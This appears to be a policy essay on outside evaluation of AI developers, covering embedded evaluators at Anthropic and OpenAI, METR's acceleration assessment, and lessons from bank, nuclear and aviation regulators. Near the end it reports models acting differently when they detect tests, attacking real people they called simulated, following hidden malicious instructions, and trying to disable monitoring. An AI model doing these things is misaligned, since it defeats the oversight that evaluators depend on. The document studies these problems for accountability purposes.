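Charnock and colleagues think such precautions, many of them common in other industries, could make deeper access safe enough. They concede that developers may lack the staff to put them in place, and that some technical methods are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use. Working on the developer's machines also makes the evaluator less independent, because it relies on the company's computers to run the right model and return the right results.

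The other main reason is the difficulty of repeating a developer's tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, says this can take a great deal of time and computing power, and may require systems that the company can't safely share. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, the company trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated this, so OpenAI instead asked outside experts to review its methods and results, and adopted some of the improvements they suggested. This was a sensible use of scarce expertise, but as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, a review of methods can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs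 the test.

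## Evaluators working inside AI companies and the precedent of bank examiners

Outside evaluators need some information that never leaves the developer, such as a model's training history. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't tell, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs.

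Earlier arrangements gave evaluators much less. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first tests for developers as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements with commitments on access. Even in October 2026, METR published a review that Anthropic had the right to veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions.

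### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive it. The team's six members use the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It does have a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's published report.

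OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. In November the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the four, likewise states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, also with limited access.

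| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Redactions | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

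METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, though it is still awkward to criticise a possible future buyer.

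Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Its rules for embedded assessments also include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Under Anthropic's stated standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Both companies still choose their own assessors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the audit reform.

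The most serious weakness in Transluce's terms is that it can't publish its results on internal-only models. It will examine at least one such model, and risks during internal use are a large part of the case for embedding evaluators at all. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and can hear complaints about access, which gives someone above OpenAI's managers a chance to act.

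Under Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask assessors to delay publication. A delay could matter if the report concerns a model about to go on sale.

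These companies invited the evaluators in and can stop inviting them. OpenAI's pilots end on their own, so it could respond to an unwelcome report by not arranging another pilot. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the same objection to Anthropic's arrangement, under which Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. But a company that ended the work after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide, which may be a strong deterrent while the public is paying attention.

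### How METR measured the pace of research

METR had begun a large assessment inside Anthropic in August, before the company announced the new access, to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. The company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

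METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a little over half a year of one person's time. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

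*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled the methods and conclusions and got more access than it had expected. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Those scores fed into Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024.

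| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. To explain the lower figure with other developers' models, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or that its models might be less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals'.

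Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but were very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

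METR could choose how to fit the trend, but it couldn't independently check the newest scores. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If Anthropic had overstated the score of its newest unreleased model by 4 points, the true rise would be 15 and the acceleration only 1.5 times. METR could have looked for such a mistake in Anthropic's records, but it couldn't run the model to check the score.

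It is hard to say whether Anthropic would have wanted a high or a low number. A high number brings the company closer to its own safety threshold but might impress investors, and Anthropic had filed to go public.

Anthropic also gave METR free access to AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, so the favour was small by comparison and probably did little to win its goodwill. A more practical risk is that the models made mistakes in analysing some of Anthropic's data. METR could reduce that risk by repeating important calculations with ordinary software.

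### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR relied on Anthropic's data but did not accept all of its conclusions. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company was less certain and gave a central estimate just below 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

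An earlier review is better evidence of independence, because METR had information of its own. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and poorly worded to support a strong conclusion. METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted that the risk was very low because its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field, supported that conclusion.

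### What the redactions removed

METR could publish its main conclusions about acceleration freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because a report explaining exactly what made one company's research faster would also show competitors what to copy. But when the subject is AI research itself, a company with even a narrow right to redact can remove most of the evidence.

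Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because the details could help other labs go faster. Brinsa reports that METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR had the right to say where redactions mattered, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, while European pesticide regulators often didn't. Readers still can't tell whether METR interpreted the evidence well. A second team with the same access could check that without publishing any secrets.

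Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra of METR had warned against relying on this kind of private judgment in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators can't simply verify companies' claims as an accountant might. She says they should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and notice if a company has picked an overly friendly evaluator. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

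Cotra did not work on the acceleration assessment or see the unredacted version. Yet in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold. She also used it to estimate how much AI was speeding up the researchers themselves. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so to double the overall rate without faster growth in computing power, the company would need to improve its algorithms about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be roughly the square of the boost to algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimated a boost to labour of 4 to 9 times, and perhaps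 10 after several months of faster progress had used up the easier ideas.

The squaring makes this estimate very sensitive to evidence the public can't see. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate of either 1.3 or 3 times. Under the same assumptions, the lower rate would imply a labour boost of about 2 to 3 times, and the higher rate a boost of 16 to 25 times.

### Bank examiners have powers that METR lacks

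When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors who sometimes work alongside employees at banks. In the United States, resident examiners work for a federal agency but spend much of their time inside one large bank, which can't choose or dismiss them. The law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime. If the examiners find a serious problem, their agency can fine the bank, order it to stop what it is doing, or remove executives.

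METR has none of these powers at Anthropic. It can complain in public if the company declines a request, but it can't make the company act on a finding. Gyges is right that comparing METR to a bank regulator is misleading on this point.

In other ways METR is in a better position. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees those banks pay, whereas METR relies on donations. Bank examination reports are also confidential, so the public normally sees neither the evidence nor the conclusions, but METR published conclusions that Anthropic's public report had not reached.

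The banking precedent also shows that legal power may achieve little if examiners don't use it. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, yet it failed to question a new risk model that halved one office's reported risk. The bank also left that office's results out of its regular reports to the OCC for several months, and the OCC was slow to ask for them.

After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 review, based on interviews with staff, described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. Decisions needed so much agreement that colleagues often weakened strong findings. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, even if some proved disruptive. His interviews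 don't show how many decisions deference changed, and staff may have found it more comfortable to blame the culture than their own judgment. But they were describing their own workplace and had little reason to invent the problem.

The New York Fed did hire more specialists. One was Carmen Segarra, whom it placed at Goldman Sachs and dismissed in 2012 after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether the finding was correct.

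American regulators also try to stop examiners from becoming too close to a bank. They typically move the lead examiner at a large bank after five years. Under a 2004 law, senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the agency before working for a bank they recently examined. In 2016 the Federal Reserve applied this restriction to more of its examiners. The drawback of rotation is that a new examiner takes time to learn how a complicated bank works.

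Rotation would be harder for AI evaluators because there are so few of them. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff often know the people they assess. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Kwak would expect cultural capture in these conditions, even if no money changed hands. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't make it easier for evaluators to criticise their friends.

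Gyges says METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, which goes too far if the check consists of finding problems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. A company can confirm such a weakness by repeating the attack, so social ties matter less than they would for a judgment that overall risk is low. Gyges's criticism applies better to what happens next, because only the company can decide to fix the weakness or delay a model.

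Apollo Research accepts part of this argument. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports.

### What governments can demand

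The European Union comes closest to giving a public body the powers of a bank examiner. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses, by up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less clear how far these powers apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

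American law mainly requires disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is partly a response to it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law gives California no general right to place inspectors inside a company or test an unreleased model. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but by agreement with their developers.

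Legal access is of limited use to a government that lacks people who know what to look for. METR gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules. Officials using their new powers may therefore draw on the expertise of an organisation that also depends on AI companies for access.

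## Which failures recur, and where reliance has worked

Evaluators have worked inside AI companies for only a few months, so most of the evidence on what goes wrong comes from older industries. The table compares five. "Disputed" means the evidence is thin or contradictory. "Absent" means inquiries and studies have not shown the failure, though it may still have happened.

| Failure | Aircraft certification | Offshore drilling | Credit ratings | Bank models | Drugs and pesticides |
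|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified inputs | Well supported | Well supported | Well supported | Well supported | Well supported |
| Tool or product tuned to pass | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Well supported | Disputed |
| Changes or findings not reported to the regulator | Well supported | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Well supported |
| Loss of in-house skill | Disputed | Well supported | Absent | Absent | Absent |
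| Checker chosen or paid by the checked | Well supported | Disputed | Well supported | Disputed | Well supported |
| Errors shared by firm and regulator | Well supported | Well supported | Well supported | Disputed | Disputed |

Unverified inputs are the only failure that appears in all five cases. But regulators accept unverified inputs all the time, so appearing in every case doesn't make them the main cause of disasters. Suppose 900 of 1,000 approvals rely on unverified data, and 1 per cent of approvals end in disaster whether or not anyone checked the data. Nine of the ten disasters would still involve unverified data.

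Regulators can also rely on unverified information when choosing what to examine. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process found that details Boeing supplied early on played a key role in determining which parts of the 737 MAX project the FAA oversaw directly. An error in those details could therefore lead the FAA not to directly oversee a part that needed checking.

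Tuning is mainly a problem in finance, because a bank can try many versions of a security or a risk model on a computer. An aircraft maker can't build 20 designs and submit the one that scores best. Nobody has shown why Bayer chose the rat strain it did, though the choice might look like tuning.

The clearest loss of skill was in offshore drilling, where the regulator's staff shrank as the work grew harder. Financial regulators never had the skill to judge credit ratings in the first place. In aviation, an international panel suspected that delegation had weakened the FAA's expertise but did not prove it.

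Some of the marks were hard to decide. Offshore regulators collected royalties and some accepted gifts, but it is unclear how much either affected safety decisions. Banks clearly produced low risk estimates where these reduced the capital they had to hold, but it is less clear that they did so deliberately.

### Concealment and honest error

When a firm hides a problem, someone there knows about it, and the regulator can find out by requiring disclosure, punishing silence, protecting employees who speak up or comparing the firm's files with another regulator's. Nobody yet knows about an error that the firm and the regulator share, so finding it requires a different method or new data.

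Different failures need different remedies. A second toxicologist reading the same pesticide dossier could not have found the nine studies missing from European files. A stricter disclosure law would not have given the offshore regulator a procedure for the pressure test at Macondo, because the industry had not written one.

A penalty for hiding known problems can backfire, since a firm can avoid it by not running the tests that would reveal them. Disclosure rules therefore work better if the regulator also says which tests a firm must run. But the regulator can require only the tests it has thought of, so it still needs people who might think of others.

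### How the NRC checks reactor calculations

Regulators that depend heavily on industry but can still disagree with it can show what makes reliance safer. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, is a good example, despite its mistakes at Davis-Besse. A company that wants approval for a reactor or a new fuel calculates what would happen in an accident, often with its own simulation software. The NRC has developed its own programs, known as codes, since the early 1970s.

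The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes what each code recalculates. FAST estimates how fuel and its metal cladding heat up and deform. TRACE simulates how water and heat flow if a reactor loses coolant, which helps show whether the cladding would stay below the legal limit of 2,200°F. SCALE and PARCS model the nuclear reactions, and MELCOR follows a severe accident through to the release of radioactive material.

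No rule requires the NRC to run these checks. In a draft plan for new reactor types, the NRC (2019) said staff should concentrate on novel designs, large uncertainties, small safety margins and unusual methods. According to the NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), staff should recalculate only a sample of a company's cases, and a manager should approve the need for each check.

If a calculation with the NRC's own code differs significantly from the company's, the staff must ask the company to explain. They can't base a finding on their own calculation alone, and the company's remains the official one. The check can therefore stop the staff from accepting a bad analysis without an explanation, but it doesn't let them replace that analysis with a good one.

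The codes are fairly cheap. Figures in the NRC's *FY2021-23 Planned Research Activities* (2021) imply that developing and maintaining FAST, SCALE and PARCS cost about $3.1 million in the 2021 financial year, including staff time. That excludes TRACE, MELCOR and most of the work of applying the codes to particular reactors. The NRC's whole research office, which also does much other work, had a budget of $80.7 million and the equivalent of 197 full-time staff.

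By comparison, the NRC's reviews of the reactor designs it certified between 1997 and 2014 cost from $14.1 million to $68.2 million each, according to NRC figures in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018). The institute, which lobbies for the industry, complained that NRC staff often demanded more detail than safety required. It had an interest in cheaper reviews, but the NRC later conceded that it had sometimes put effort into matters that may not have deserved it.

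Sharing codes and experiments keeps costs down. SCALE has about 8,000 users, including 33 foreign regulators, and partner countries test the NRC's reactor codes and report errors, according to the NRC's *Computer Codes*. The NRC also joins international experiments that give it data from outside the companies it regulates. It contributed $850,000 to one fuel-testing project that cost about $18.9 million.

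### What the NRC still borrows

The NRC has its own code but still relies on industry data. Staff often run the code with reactor design parameters from the company's application. The NRC also seeks data on new fuel materials from the companies that make them, and its risk models use equipment failure records from an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

If a company reports the wrong size for a valve and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses that figure in its own calculation, both calculations could be wrong in the same way. The NRC tells staff to understand the basis for a company's figures before using them, which may catch an implausible one. Staff may also use the same computer code as the company if enough experimental evidence supports it, but their check is then less likely to catch a mistake in the code.

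In 2001, the NRC was advised to keep requiring companies to supply working copies of their codes. Working copies let staff change an assumption and see how much the answer changes, which they can't do with a printed result.

The review of a small reactor designed by NuScale shows that a capable regulator can rely on a company's information and still get its design changed. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes 29 especially difficult issues. One was that boron, which absorbs neutrons, might become unevenly distributed in the cooling water after an emergency system activated, allowing the nuclear reaction to restart. NuScale made substantial design changes during the review, some in response to the staff's concerns, and the staff ran more of their own calculations on the new design.

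The NRC does not say that its staff found these problems by using its codes, so the review is better evidence of the staff's skill than of what the codes added. But the staff's skill is hard to separate from the codes, since the NRC considers developing and running them perhaps the most efficient way for staff to learn how a reactor behaves in an accident. An agency that stopped doing its own calculations to save money might gradually lose the people who could question a company's calculations.

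### Pressure on the NRC's independence

In May 2025, President Trump's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and cut staff, but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that reviews of reactor designs now face 18-month deadlines and that Energy Department officials sit on the board steering the reforms. Congress had kept that department, which promotes nuclear technology, separate from the NRC to avoid a conflict of interest.

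In April 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed making more use of reactor tests by the Energy Department and the Department of War. "We're going to build on that work, not repeat it," said Jeremy Bowen, who directs its office for advanced reactors. Using these tests is reasonable because measurements from a working reactor can reveal things that no simulation would.

However, the NRC designed its codes mainly for conventional water-cooled reactors, and for many newer designs it is adapting the Energy Department's codes instead. This saves it many millions of dollars. But if the department has misunderstood how a new coolant behaves, the same mistake could affect both the department's tests of the reactor and the NRC's check of the results.

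The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, broadly supports the rewrite of the NRC's licensing rules. But in its letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing* (2026), the committee warned that changing so much so quickly could produce contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements might create new safety weaknesses. One proposal could end the NRC's oversight of suppliers for reactors that repeat an earlier design. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) also cautioned that the reforms must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independence.

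### Manufacturers in accident investigations

The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, relies on industry even more openly. Under its "party system", manufacturers, airlines and unions help investigate accidents. The NTSB (2024) says they supply technical expertise it may not have.

The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the limits on the parties' role in its investigations. The FAA takes part by law, but the NTSB chooses the other parties and admits only people with useful technical knowledge. It excludes lawyers, and all participants report to the NTSB. They help gather the facts and check the factual reports for accuracy. NTSB staff then analyse the facts without them, though each party may submit its own conclusions. The board's five members, who serve fixed terms, vote on the probable cause.

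Involving several parties probably also helps. An airline has little reason to let a manufacturer blame the pilots for a faulty part, and the pilots' union has even less. This protection is weaker if every party benefits from the same mistake or shares the same wrong assumption.

The system came under scrutiny after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996. Boeing failed to give investigators an earlier study of fuel-tank vapours in military 747s, after telling them it had no such research. The NTSB controlled the analysis, but that did not ensure it received all the evidence. It still had enough other evidence to conclude in 2000 that vapour in the centre fuel tank had exploded.

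The NTSB had commissioned the research organisation RAND to study its methods. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies*, found that the party system worked well in most circumstances, despite its conflicts of interest. It also raised concerns about the NTSB's lack of training and equipment. Salon (1999) reported that NTSB staff worked an average of 52 hours a week, and that 40 per cent of the most experienced said they were getting no training. An overworked investigator is more likely to accept a manufacturer's explanation because she has no time to test another.

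Taking part in an NTSB investigation does not protect a party from blame. Aerocorner's *What Is the NTSB?* notes that the NTSB criticised the FAA's oversight in its report on the Alaska Airlines panel blowout. In its report on a mid-air collision over the Potomac River, the NTSB also faulted the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway approach.

Accident investigators have an advantage over regulators because the failure has already happened, so they can check a manufacturer's theory against wreckage and flight recordings. A regulator approving a new design has to judge failures that may never occur.

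### What the successes share

The NRC, the NTSB and the FDA's drug reviewers all depend on companies for facts but can still reach conclusions those companies dislike. They share several advantages, though other regulators have had some of them and failed.

**Access to raw inputs.** FDA reviewers can rerun a company's analysis from patients' records. Such access helps only if reviewers notice what is in the records. European officials had the same rat study of ethoprophos as American reviewers but missed the pesticide's effects on behaviour for about a decade.

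A second tool, such as a separate code, can expose a mistake in a company's method. But a rating agency that had its own model often set the result aside when it was bad for a customer. The second tool does not always have to be different, since the engineers in Gujarat exposed false readings with the auditors' own methods.

**Enough skill to disagree** comes closest to being essential, because regulators can't question results they don't understand. The inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the acid deposits but did not recognise the danger. Von Knebel warns that temporary access to outside experts can deepen an agency's dependence if its own staff don't learn from them. But skill alone is not enough. S&P's analysts knew their mortgage model was too lenient and could not get a replacement funded.

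The NRC and the FDA can withhold approval, which gives companies a reason to answer their questions. The offshore regulator had that power too, but it approved BP's plan within about 90 minutes. The NTSB can find the cause of a crash without the power to refuse approval or write safety rules, but it then has to persuade the FAA or the manufacturer to act.

Some regulators had enough information and power to act but still hesitated. The NRC let Davis-Besse keep running although it estimated that the risk was higher than it generally accepted, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after predicting more crashes. Both might have acted sooner if they had decided in advance what level of risk would require a shutdown or grounding. Bank regulators do penalize unexpected trading losses automatically, but the penalty is often too small to make understating risk unprofitable.

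## Where AI tools that oversee AI differ from industry models

The NRC's simulation codes have little in common with the reactors they check, whereas a grader model may be a copy of the model it checks. The grader's developer may also replace it within months. Some differences between AI tools and industry models make the lessons of older industries harder to apply to AI, while others give AI evaluators options that no bank supervisor or aviation inspector has had.

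### The debate over borrowing from other industries

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make a detailed case for borrowing from other industries. They admire how farmers, processing plants and government inspectors each test milk separately, so that one of them is likely to catch contamination that another missed. They conclude from the 737 MAX that AI auditors must be independent of developers and have enough expertise to avoid becoming rubber stamps. They don't claim that other industries have solved AI's distinctive problems, and they point out that food safety rests on more than a century of research.

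In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that a developer can't govern its own models at all, any more than a football team can referee its own match. He cites drug approval and bank supervision as fields where an outside body can inspect the firms it judges. These precedents are less clear-cut than he suggests, since the FDA judges trials that manufacturers ran and the Basel rules let banks estimate their own risks.

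Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted a more specific rule, that no organisation should audit a developer after providing services to it. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which combines assessment with help debugging training, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

A Fortune article (2026) points out that if Boeing found a structural problem in an aircraft, it would not decide alone whether the aircraft could fly. That is true in law, but the FAA can decide well only if it knows about the problem.

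Sceptics mostly doubt that AI is ready for such methods. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) borrows from aviation and clinical research, but concedes that AI changes quickly and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. Cotra doubts that evaluators can yet work like accountants, and says that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute.

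American bank regulators have also held back from advising banks on generative AI and AI agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, explains how banks can catch errors in their models but excludes both technologies as "novel and rapidly evolving". In July the agencies were still only planning to request information about them, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The exclusion is a reason for caution, but the regulators didn't identify any principle that fails for AI.

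AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a bill in the US House that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, and a Connecticut law that sets up a pilot scheme for similar organisations. Supporters say private auditors would understand the technology better than any government agency. But developers would usually choose and pay them, much as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. The article instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. This would give insurers a better incentive than auditors have, but insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

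Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes adapting a model from finance in which the industry writes binding rules under government oversight. Rival developers have the expertise to write such rules, but they might settle on a standard they can all easily meet, as the oil industry was accused of doing.

### Graders that share a flaw

A model can be asked to check its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* found that telling a model it had written something made little difference to its verdict. Whether it reviewed the work in the conversation where it had produced it mattered much more. In one test, models wrote code and then rated it. Working code outscored failing code about 99 per cent of the time when they rated it in a fresh conversation, but only 89 per cent when they rated it in the same reply. In another test, a model was five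 times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files when it reviewed the code in the original conversation.

In one respect, a model is easier to use as a checker than a person. An evaluator can give a model's work to a fresh copy that has no record of producing it, whereas an engineer can't forget that she drew up a design. The fresh copy will still lack any knowledge that the original lacked.

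Graders are also more general than industry models. A German bank might have more than 100 risk models, so a mistake in one would affect only some of its loans. An evaluator may use one grader to look for deception, sabotage and cheating in every record, and a blind spot in it could affect all three searches.

Adding more graders helps less than one might expect, as Kohli's panel of nine showed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors had been unrelated.

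Older industries have a milder version of this problem. Boeing and the FAA both assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and bank regulators' guidance tells banks to consider whether several of their models rely on the same assumptions or data. The generality of AI graders does make repairs easier, because an evaluator that has corrected a grader's blind spot can rerun the grader on every old record.

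### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars did the same, reducing pollution only during laboratory emissions tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to behave this way without anyone intending it.

Researchers first noticed the problem with the cars by measuring emissions on the road. An equivalent check is harder for AI because a language model often receives the same kind of text in the laboratory and in real life. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) calls the boundary between them "fuzzier" for a language model than for a person. Mythos 5 confused the two when it claimed that the real people it was attacking were simulated.

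When a model recognises that it is being tested, its writing may change more than its performance. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes earlier studies in which models that inferred they were in a test gave longer and more cautious answers without necessarily doing the task better. An AI grader that responded the same way might reach the same wrong verdict and only explain it at greater length.

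### Models that change within months

The German supervisor required a bank to use a risk model for three years before approving it, and few AI graders would last that long. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

An evaluator may not know that a model has changed. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that researchers repeated an experiment on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with their own software and settings unchanged, and got different results from the ones they had published. An unannounced change by Google might explain this, but outsiders can't check because the model is closed. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to the same version of a model after its developer replaces it.

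An evaluator can keep its grader from changing by using an open-weight model, though that grader will gradually fall behind the models it checks. The evaluator can also retest a closed grader whenever the developer announces an update. Running a few hundred test records might take only hours, so rapid change is a much bigger problem for methods that need years of results.

### Catastrophes leave no record

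Nobody can backtest a prediction about an AI catastrophe the way a regulator can backtest a bank's trading model against daily losses, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

Tests of lesser misconduct give only limited assurance. If a model completes 30,000 test tasks without trying to disable its monitoring, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it would try in fewer than about one in 10,000 similar tasks. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, it could still make up to 100 attempts a day. The calculation also wouldn't apply to tasks unlike those tested.

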